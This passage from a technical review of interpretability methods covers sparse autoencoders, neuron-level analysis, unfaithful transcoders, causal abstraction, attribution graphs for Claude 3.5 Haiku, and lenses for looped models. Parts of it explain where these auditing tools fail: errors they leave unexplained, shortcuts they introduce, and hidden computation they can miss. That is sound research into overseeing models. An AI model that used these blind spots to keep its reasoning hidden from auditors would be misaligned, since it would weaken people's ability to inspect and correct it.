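satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, so such a dictionary can still learn a great deal from the data. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on most tests. They explained 58 and 60 percent of the variance, compared with 79 percent for the looser version and 85 percent for an ordinary dictionary. On causal editing they scored between 0.57 and 0.63. When the activation patterns were fixed, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

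A fully random set of directions equaled the ordinary dictionary only on sparse probing, where both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will separate two groups of texts by luck. Training therefore improves a dictionary's scores on most tests, but a high score on any of them is weak evidence that the dictionary's features are the network's own.

Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable-looking features for transformers with random weights, and their usual summary scores are about as good as for trained transformers. One possible reason is that text itself is made of sparse, meaningful parts. A random network still turns every occurrence of "Paris" into the same initial vector, so a dictionary can have a feature that is active on "Paris" and gets a clear description. Some features of trained transformers clearly come from learned computation,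 but the average score does not distinguish them from the rest.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If there were one correct set of features, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should both find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. When two dictionaries of 131,000 features each were trained on Llama 3 8B, about 30 percent of the features in one had a counterpart in the other.

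The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2 percent of the features strictly matched one in the reference, and with 50 million, 29 percent did. The dictionaries trained on less data still reconstructed activations about as well as the reference, and in several settings they got better interpretability scores. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on less data approach the same features as one trained on the full data, but only if the training objective has a single best set of features and training finds it.

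There may be no single best set of features. If activations spread evenly in all directions of a plane, any two perpendicular directions describe them equally well, so two dictionaries can cover the same plane without sharing either feature. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice. The features that change between training runs cluster in small groups of dimensions that stay the same, and these features contribute little to reconstruction. The instability is therefore less worrying for reconstructing activations, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to identify one feature as the place where the network holds an intermediate value.

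The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first. The second dictionary split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The error term is the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts this error from the original activation. The map accounted for about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of the variation in its length, so much of the error is not random noise.

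Missing features would produce this pattern. In the example with ten features, the error consists of the nine rare ones, and a linear map predicts it perfectly by removing the common feature from the activation. Engels and colleagues found that the unpredictable half of the error contained fewer unlearned features than the predictable half. The unpredictable half may come partly from mistakes in choosing which features are active, or from quantities that do not lie along fixed directions, such as Claude's line-break count. Larger dictionaries also had trouble with mostly the same texts as smaller ones, so making a dictionary bigger does not easily fix the problem.

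Whether these errors do unusual damage depends on which random changes they are compared with. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their reconstructions and found that the model's predictions changed much more than after a random change of the same size, which suggested that the errors removed something especially important. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used random changes that better resembled the natural variation of activations, and the errors' effect was no longer unusually large. An auditor still cannot learn from such averages what the error contains on a particular prompt.

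A very small error can decide the answer. Suppose the four-coordinate network stores a ten times as strongly as before and its next layer compensates by dividing the product by ten:

before the layer: (0, 0, 10a, b)

The variance of 10a is 100 and that of b is 1. A dictionary with features for a alone explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99 percent, and leaves all of b in the error. But the answer is the product ab, so if the reconstruction replaces the original vector, b becomes zero and the network gives each answer a probability of 50 percent on every input. The size of a quantity doesn't show how important it is, because a later layer can multiply it by a large weight.

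A dictionary can also miss a feature because it is rare. In a question about the Taj Mahal, the intermediate value "India" decides the answer, but if India matters in only one text out of 10,000, adding a feature for it would barely lower the training loss of a dictionary trained on ordinary text. Attribution graphs include the error terms, so a reader can see that an unexplained part influenced the answer, but not what that part represents.

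### Where sparse features have been useful

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. A dictionary can suggest a good hypothesis without being complete or unique. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the clearest demonstrations of this. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it learned to rely on gender. They found the features that most influenced the classifier and switched off those that a person judged to be about gender. On biographies without this correlation, its accuracy rose from about 62 to 88 percent. The person needed no balanced data to choose the features, and the change in accuracy is evidence about them that does not depend on their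 descriptions.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that most of the disappointing results come from tasks where researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change. For those tasks, a probe or another simple method is often better. A dictionary has an advantage when researchers don't yet know what to look for, and a wrong suggestion wastes only the time needed to test it. The argument does not help researchers interpret a null result, because if no feature for a concept is active, the concept may be in the dictionary's reconstruction error, split among several features, or absent.

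### Back to individual neurons

A feed-forward block already contains a natural set of units, its neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the block's input, called its activation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, the neuron then adds this number times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Leaving out a possible constant, the block's output is

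feed-forward(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + …

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its vector. The sum has the same form as a dictionary's reconstruction, but it has no error term because the network itself computes its output in this way. There is also nothing to train, so two auditors who examine the same model get the same units.

Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts.

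In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread such cases. Cammarata had helped make the original case for superposition, but now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, and about another 7 percent have two related jobs. Neurons often acquire further meanings in small steps. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

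Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only 1.7 percent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90 percent figure. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, in a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons, Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 percent. Because the tools and the standard for success also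 changed, even this increase does not measure better understanding alone.

A neuron's output may be simpler than the list of texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active on text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of one of the Gospels. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. But they read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, so their interpretations share that lens's limits. The exact sum shows that a vector is part of the block's output, but a list of words may not capture what later layers do with that vector.

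### How many neurons an auditor has to read

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a feed-forward block about as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does. Roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. On questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carried out particular steps, such as finding the state, and steering them changed the answer. The steering results are direct evidence that neurons can reveal an intermediate value.

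*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's average prediction loss by 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description, a language model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to distinguish. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a replacement could repair.

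Like a high explained variance, the small rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so an intermediate value that matters only on rare prompts hardly affects it. The remaining 7.8 percent of neurons is also still a lot to read, at 320 per layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token.

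### What exact coverage leaves to interpret

Everything a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream is an exact sum over listed neurons, and that sum includes anything too small or too rare for a dictionary to learn. An auditor can therefore switch off any group of these neurons and measure the effect without an unexplained remainder. This applies only to the feed-forward blocks. Attention also writes to the residual stream, and in the filler-token experiments attention carried values from the dots to the answer.

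The neurons also have to be read together. In the four-coordinate network, two neurons can multiply a and b, one active only when both values are +1 and the other only when both are −1. Each neuron has a simple and correct description, but only the two descriptions together show that the layer tests whether a and b agree.

Two neurons are easy to combine, but 320 active neurons in one layer form 51,040 pairs. Shone and Dunlap found that facts in language models usually depend on many neurons, though these were generally related to the fact. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a more basic worry, that understanding some of what each neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks.

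## Small Boolean networks: explanations that match the output and misplace the steps

A transcoder can match the correct outputs and still misrepresent the steps that produced them, because different procedures can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Researchers have therefore tested transcoders and other explanations on networks small enough to check by hand or by exhaustive search.

### A rule that becomes a memorised case

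Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note from Anthropic, uses a network that replaces every input number with its absolute value. Two neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network's inputs and outputs finds almost exactly the two features per coordinate that the formula suggests.

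Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5 percent of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to p and outputs p, and the ordinary features for the first three coordinates changed direction so that they don't activate on p. The network itself processes p the same way as any other input, so the new feature describes a mechanism the network doesn't have.

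The sparsity penalty favours memorising p, because applying the rule to p takes three active features and recalling it takes one. If p makes up 5 percent of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often p occurs and how strongly training favours sparsity.

A simplified memorising transcoder, for inputs that are not negative, could compute

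y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

and likewise for y₂ and y₃, with the first term as a single feature that all three outputs share. It is right on p, and right whenever only one of the three coordinates is nonzero. But it turns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) into (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), and for (0.5, 0.4, 0) it gives a first output of 0.1 instead of 0.5. If most coordinates are usually zero, such inputs are rare and the errors hardly affect the average.

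Olah's proposed remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs. At p, a small increase in x₁ raises only y₁ in the real network. In the memorising transcoder it raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ together, because they share a feature. For these three coordinates the network's Jacobian is the identity matrix and the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. Training can penalise the difference,

|J(layer) − J(transcoder)|²

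which is 6 here, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive, but random nudges give a cheap estimate.

In the toy network, this penalty removed the memorising feature, though some of the others stayed slightly tilted. A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty in an unintended way, by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where neurons that serve several concepts would blur the Jacobian, and presents the note as preliminary. A memorising feature isn't always a mistake, because language models do memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for them.

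### Two steps rewritten as one

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's actual input, which limits how far it can diverge from the network. A cross-layer transcoder's features also write to later layers, so they can bypass whatever the network computes in between.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrates this on a network with hand-set weights. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

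e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), k = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

z = ReLU(e + f + g + k − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for g and k with the other pair. The answer z is therefore 1 when the two values in each pair differ, and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder can replace these two steps with a lookup table. The feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active only on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), where it equals 1. It can write 1 to e and g in the first layer's output and 1 to z in the second layer's output. Twelve such features reproduce the network on all 16 inputs, because the other four inputs leave every output at zero. The table below counts the active features for the true two-step rule, for a lookup table that covers only the first layer, and for one that covers both layers.

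| Inputs | How many | Two-step rule | Lookup, first layer only | Lookup, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Memorising the first layer reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.25, and any transcoder can do this. Skipping the second step reduces it by another 0.25, but only a cross-layer transcoder can do that. The full lookup table needs twelve features and the rule needs only five, but the penalty depends on how many features are active, not on the size of the dictionary.

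Anthropic's penalty grows with a feature's strength times the length of the vector formed by joining everything the feature writes, and it levels off for large values, so it is not a pure count. Before it levels off, the two-step rule has a penalty of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 when both pairs differ. The lookup feature writes three ones, so its penalty is √3, or about 1.73. In general, writing equally to N layers gives a penalty of √N instead of N.

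The researchers suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results. The lookup feature would then have a total length of √2 + 1, or 2.41, the same as a lookup table for the first layer followed by a real second step. This would remove the reward for skipping the step but not the reward for memorising. One researcher who tried the change on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how the active features were spread across the layers.

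When the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on their network, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its lookup table differed somewhat from the one above, with eight features, four of which detected the inputs whose answer is 1. Ordinary transcoders, trained on one layer each, found the second step.

No score computed on the 16 Boolean inputs can reveal the error, but an intervention can. On (1, −1, 1, −1), both e and g are 1. Setting e to zero after the first layer changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, while the lookup table still predicts 1 because its feature depends only on the original inputs. A non-Boolean input can also reveal the error. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives e = 2 and z = 1, but no lookup feature is active, so the table gives 0.

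### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

The evidence from real models is indirect. In the smallest GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs from a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the support for the predicted word came from features in the first two layers, whereas in graphs from ordinary transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across the layers. Different teams made the two kinds of Gemma transcoder, so some of that difference may be due to how they were trained.

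The two tools also gave different accounts of one prediction. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a common software licence, Gemma predicts "sell". In the ordinary transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. Reversing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph looked like recall of a memorised text. The intervention makes the ordinary transcoders' account more likely, but the researchers accept that the model may be using a shallow lookup.

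The results in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are more mixed. Their transcoder for Qwen3-8B activates exactly 360 features per token and can distribute them freely over 36 layers. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, with a peak of 14.4 features per token at layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8 although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain both figures by noting that early features can write to later layers. This also makes skipped steps possible, but it doesn't show that this transcoder skipped any.

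Cross-layer features are useful because a model often repeats the same information through many layers, and ordinary transcoders need a new feature each time. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which presented Anthropic's attribution graphs, cross-layer features shortened the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they reduced a chain of seven Copenhagen features to a few features in layer 1. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The shorter graph omitted this, which is an error if the model really works that way. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that persists through ten layers can look the same as a shortcut that skips ten layers of computation.

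### How many circuits fit one network

Penalising shortcuts would not guarantee a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. They then searched for every explanation that passed the usual tests.

One approach first locates a circuit and then interprets it. The researchers cut away neurons and connections and kept all 85 of the resulting circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates such that each gate's value follows from the gates before it. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

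For example, suppose a neuron's activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, so that it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The neuron looks like an OR gate if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and like an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Later neurons rule out some combinations of such choices, but many remain possible.

In the other approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test each candidate set of neurons by transplanting its activations from another run and comparing the output with the algorithm's prediction. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements of their intermediate values that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm. They therefore could not tell from these tests which algorithm the network used, or where.

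The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

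XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so agreement is a weak test. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But they had designed those layers to be as small as the toy networks, so the result doesn't show how ambiguous a large network is as a whole.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured something similar in small language models. The study built on a demonstration by Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to the intermediate value, "Simba". Yavuz wrote questions of this type and, for each, chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate value. Replacing all 12 activations made the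 model prefer the intermediate value in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing those of 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the model's preference. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The two subsets need not be rival explanations, since the network may use both, but then it is incomplete to say that one of them holds the intermediate value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a comparable case in Llama-2 7B, where several parallel pathways write the same answer.

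In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The answer depended on these neurons, but they probably did not hold the name of any particular city.

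### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

The networks of Méloux and colleagues are small enough for their neurons to serve as the units of explanation. In larger networks, an algorithm's intermediate value may be spread over many neurons. Researchers using the causal abstraction framework therefore pass a layer's activations through an invertible function, called the alignment map, and look for the value in the result. They swap the part that corresponds to the value between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. If the output always matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

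How much this establishes depends on the maps allowed. In the four-coordinate network, the state before the multiplying layer is (0, 0, a, b). Take an algorithm in which the product ab is already there, and use the map

(a, b) → (ab, b)

which is invertible as long as b is not zero. Now swap the first number for the product a′b′ from another input. Converting back gives a new value of a′b′/b for a and leaves b alone. The next layer multiplies them:

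(a′b′/b) · b = a′b′

This output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs. However, the map computed the product itself, then set the activations so that the network's own multiplication would cancel the division. The test would therefore place the product one layer too early.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is nearly always possible. Their theorem has five premises:

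1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign separate ones to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second premise means that the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate any intermediate value in the algorithm from them. After a swap, the map has to convert the new combination of values into activations that produce the algorithm's answer, and the third premise ensures that such activations exist. So for any algorithm that solves the task, some map aligns the network with it perfectly. Sutter and colleagues show that the second premise almost certainly holds for transformers with random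 weights if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, but training can find one. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments. Flexible maps aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with models of every size, even with random weights. A random network cannot do the task, so the fifth premise fails, but the alignment still works. In such a case the method has not discovered an algorithm in the network.

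The apparent location of a computation was just as unstable, because it changed with the type of map used. In a three-layer network that compares two pairs of vectors, linear maps found the results of the comparisons reliably in the early layers but much less so in the third. With flexible maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in all three layers.

### Restricting the maps

One obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. This works in the four-coordinate example if the swap moves only one direction. Such a swap carries over some share of the difference in a and some share of the difference in b. To give the right answer on every pair of inputs, both shares would have to exceed one half, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Swapping both coordinates at once would pass the test, but only because it replaces everything the output depends on.

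Some restriction seems unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that without one, any two circuits with superfluous parts would count as equivalent. But a linear map can miss a value that the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found such a value with a causal role in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way.

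Testing on new inputs can also rule out some rival explanations, but not all. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with others, the alignment failed, which suggests that the maps had memorised the training names. The Boolean lookup table fails on non-Boolean inputs for a similar reason. But the map (a, b) → (ab, b) keeps working for all nonzero numbers because it contains a general rule, even though the network hasn't carried out that rule yet.

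Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still combine this neuron and the direction that makes the model choose "is" or "are" into one feature. Swapping that feature between sentences then changes the verb, as if the model chose singular or plural by gender. Makelov and colleagues describe a case in which the swap opened a normally dormant path. Here the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary runs, so checking for dormant paths would not expose the mistake.

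The researchers found such "parasite features" in models trained on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition. Their maps were linear, though slightly more flexible than the commonly used rotations. Even with simple maps, therefore, a perfect score under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

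*Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For transplants, these include the assumptions that the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways and that the transplant doesn't open dormant ones. Readers could then tell which rival explanations the researchers had excluded by experiment and which by assumption, though stating the assumptions would not make an explanation unique.

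### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied cross-layer transcoders to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their clearest examples, the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the resulting graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct lookup from city to answer would not explain this change. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two steps and a shortcut.

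Interventions on these graphs need careful reading because the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew over further layers.

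The largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features, left 21.7 percent of its target unexplained. In a graph, this remainder appears as error nodes, which have no inputs to trace. For a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features for refusing the request, but not how the model had recognised it as harmful.

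A common measure of coverage is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt and runs through features, rather than starting at an error node. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B averaged 62 percent over 100 prompts. But an explanation with the wrong steps can also score high. The lookup table for the small Boolean network would score 100 percent because it has no reconstruction error.

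This measure also leaves out the choice of where to attend. The graphs take that choice as given, even when it is the main step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed the same word, "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945 but didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

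A graph of active features also leaves out inactive ones unless someone adds them by hand. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. That suppression can be the reason the model answers at all.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective judgement of a method they developed themselves, and they say even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find one would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

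## Looped models: three reasons why a lens finds nothing

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. This adds computation without adding weights, so the model can do more steps of work without writing any of them out. If a lens finds no intermediate values in such a model, the reason may lie in the model or in the lens.

Much of the research uses two open models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. Ouro-2.6B passes the residual stream through all 48 of its layers four times. Its developers trained the output of every pass to predict the next token, so the unembedding can decode each output directly. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only a core of four layers, which runs sixteen times in the experiments below. Two layers before the core encode the prompt, and two layers after it, called the coda, prepare the output. The core starts from random numbers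 and receives the encoded prompt at every recurrence.

### Two lenses that disagree

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. They gave it short calculations such as (9 + 8) * 2, told it to answer immediately, and read its activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs a vector through the coda before the unembedding. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits for the same vector. The results were reversed after the first core layer, where the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification". In a normal run the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, which probably explains why it reads that layer best.

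The researchers then used the better layer for each lens and followed 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. For 2 * 3 + 1, if the model works step by step, 6 should appear before 7. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the first few recurrences, with the final answer ahead.

Huginn may have performed few hidden steps for a lens to find. It solved only 19 percent of the full set of calculations. On school mathematics problems, going from 4 to 32 recurrences raised its accuracy from 3.1 to 4.9 percent, while writing out its reasoning raised it to between 25 and 38 percent, depending on the scoring. Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they accept that their lenses could miss some forms of hidden steps.

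### Aiming a lens at each loop

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted Jacobian lenses to both models by treating every run of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. A lens aimed at Ouro's final layer showed punctuation throughout the first three loops. On its own, this would suggest that the model does nothing meaningful until the fourth. The researchers then fitted a lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop:

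J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(end of loop) / ∂h(ℓ)

On the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop's lens showed words for footwear. The lenses for the second, third and fourth loops showed "Italy".

In Huginn, a lens worked only for the one or two recurrences before its target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at recurrence 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at recurrences 2 and 3, one aimed at recurrence 8 did so at recurrence 7, and one aimed at the end did so at recurrences 14 and 15. The answer was readable throughout, but each lens showed it at different recurrences.

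The spacing of the lenses can also create a false trend. With targets only at recurrences 4, 8, 12 and 16, readable content seemed to build up as the model ran, but with a target at every recurrence, it rose at first and then stayed roughly level until the coda.

### Why long distances cancel the signal

A Jacobian lens averages over contexts, and contexts agree less the further away the target is. Suppose that each recurrence either keeps the effect of some direction or reverses its sign, depending on the context, and keeps it with probability p. If the recurrences are independent, the average effect after k of them is

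(2p − 1)^k

For p = 0.9, the average effect is 0.8 after one recurrence, 0.64 after two and 0.03 after sixteen, although the effect has size 1 in every context. A direction that never reverses keeps an average effect of 1 after any number of recurrences. A lens can therefore miss most of a vector and still show a few concepts.

Wang and Reid measured this loss in Ouro. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the average Jacobian has size 1.24 one layer before its target and between 0.13 and 0.3 at distances of more than one loop. Qwen 3.6 27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers, shows a similar decline. They also tested whether "Italy" survives the mapping from one layer to another when both layers contain it:

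| Mapping | Distance in layers | Overall similarity (cosine) | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to final layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within a loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The mapping between Ouro's loops fails despite its higher overall similarity, so distance alone does not explain the failure. Wang and Reid propose that each loop ends by converting its results into a form the unembedding can read, and that the next loop converts them back nonlinearly. An average linear map cannot capture this conversion. The table's data come from only one riddle, but interventions also suggest that the loop boundary matters. Removing the direction for a question's key concept in the second loop alone changed none of 42 correct answers, apparently because the third loop rebuilds the concept. Removing it in all the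 remaining loops changed 12.

Despite that null result, later loops do depend on what the second loop computes. When the researchers removed ten lens directions from the second loop instead of one, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. Later loops can therefore make up for losing one direction but usually not ten.

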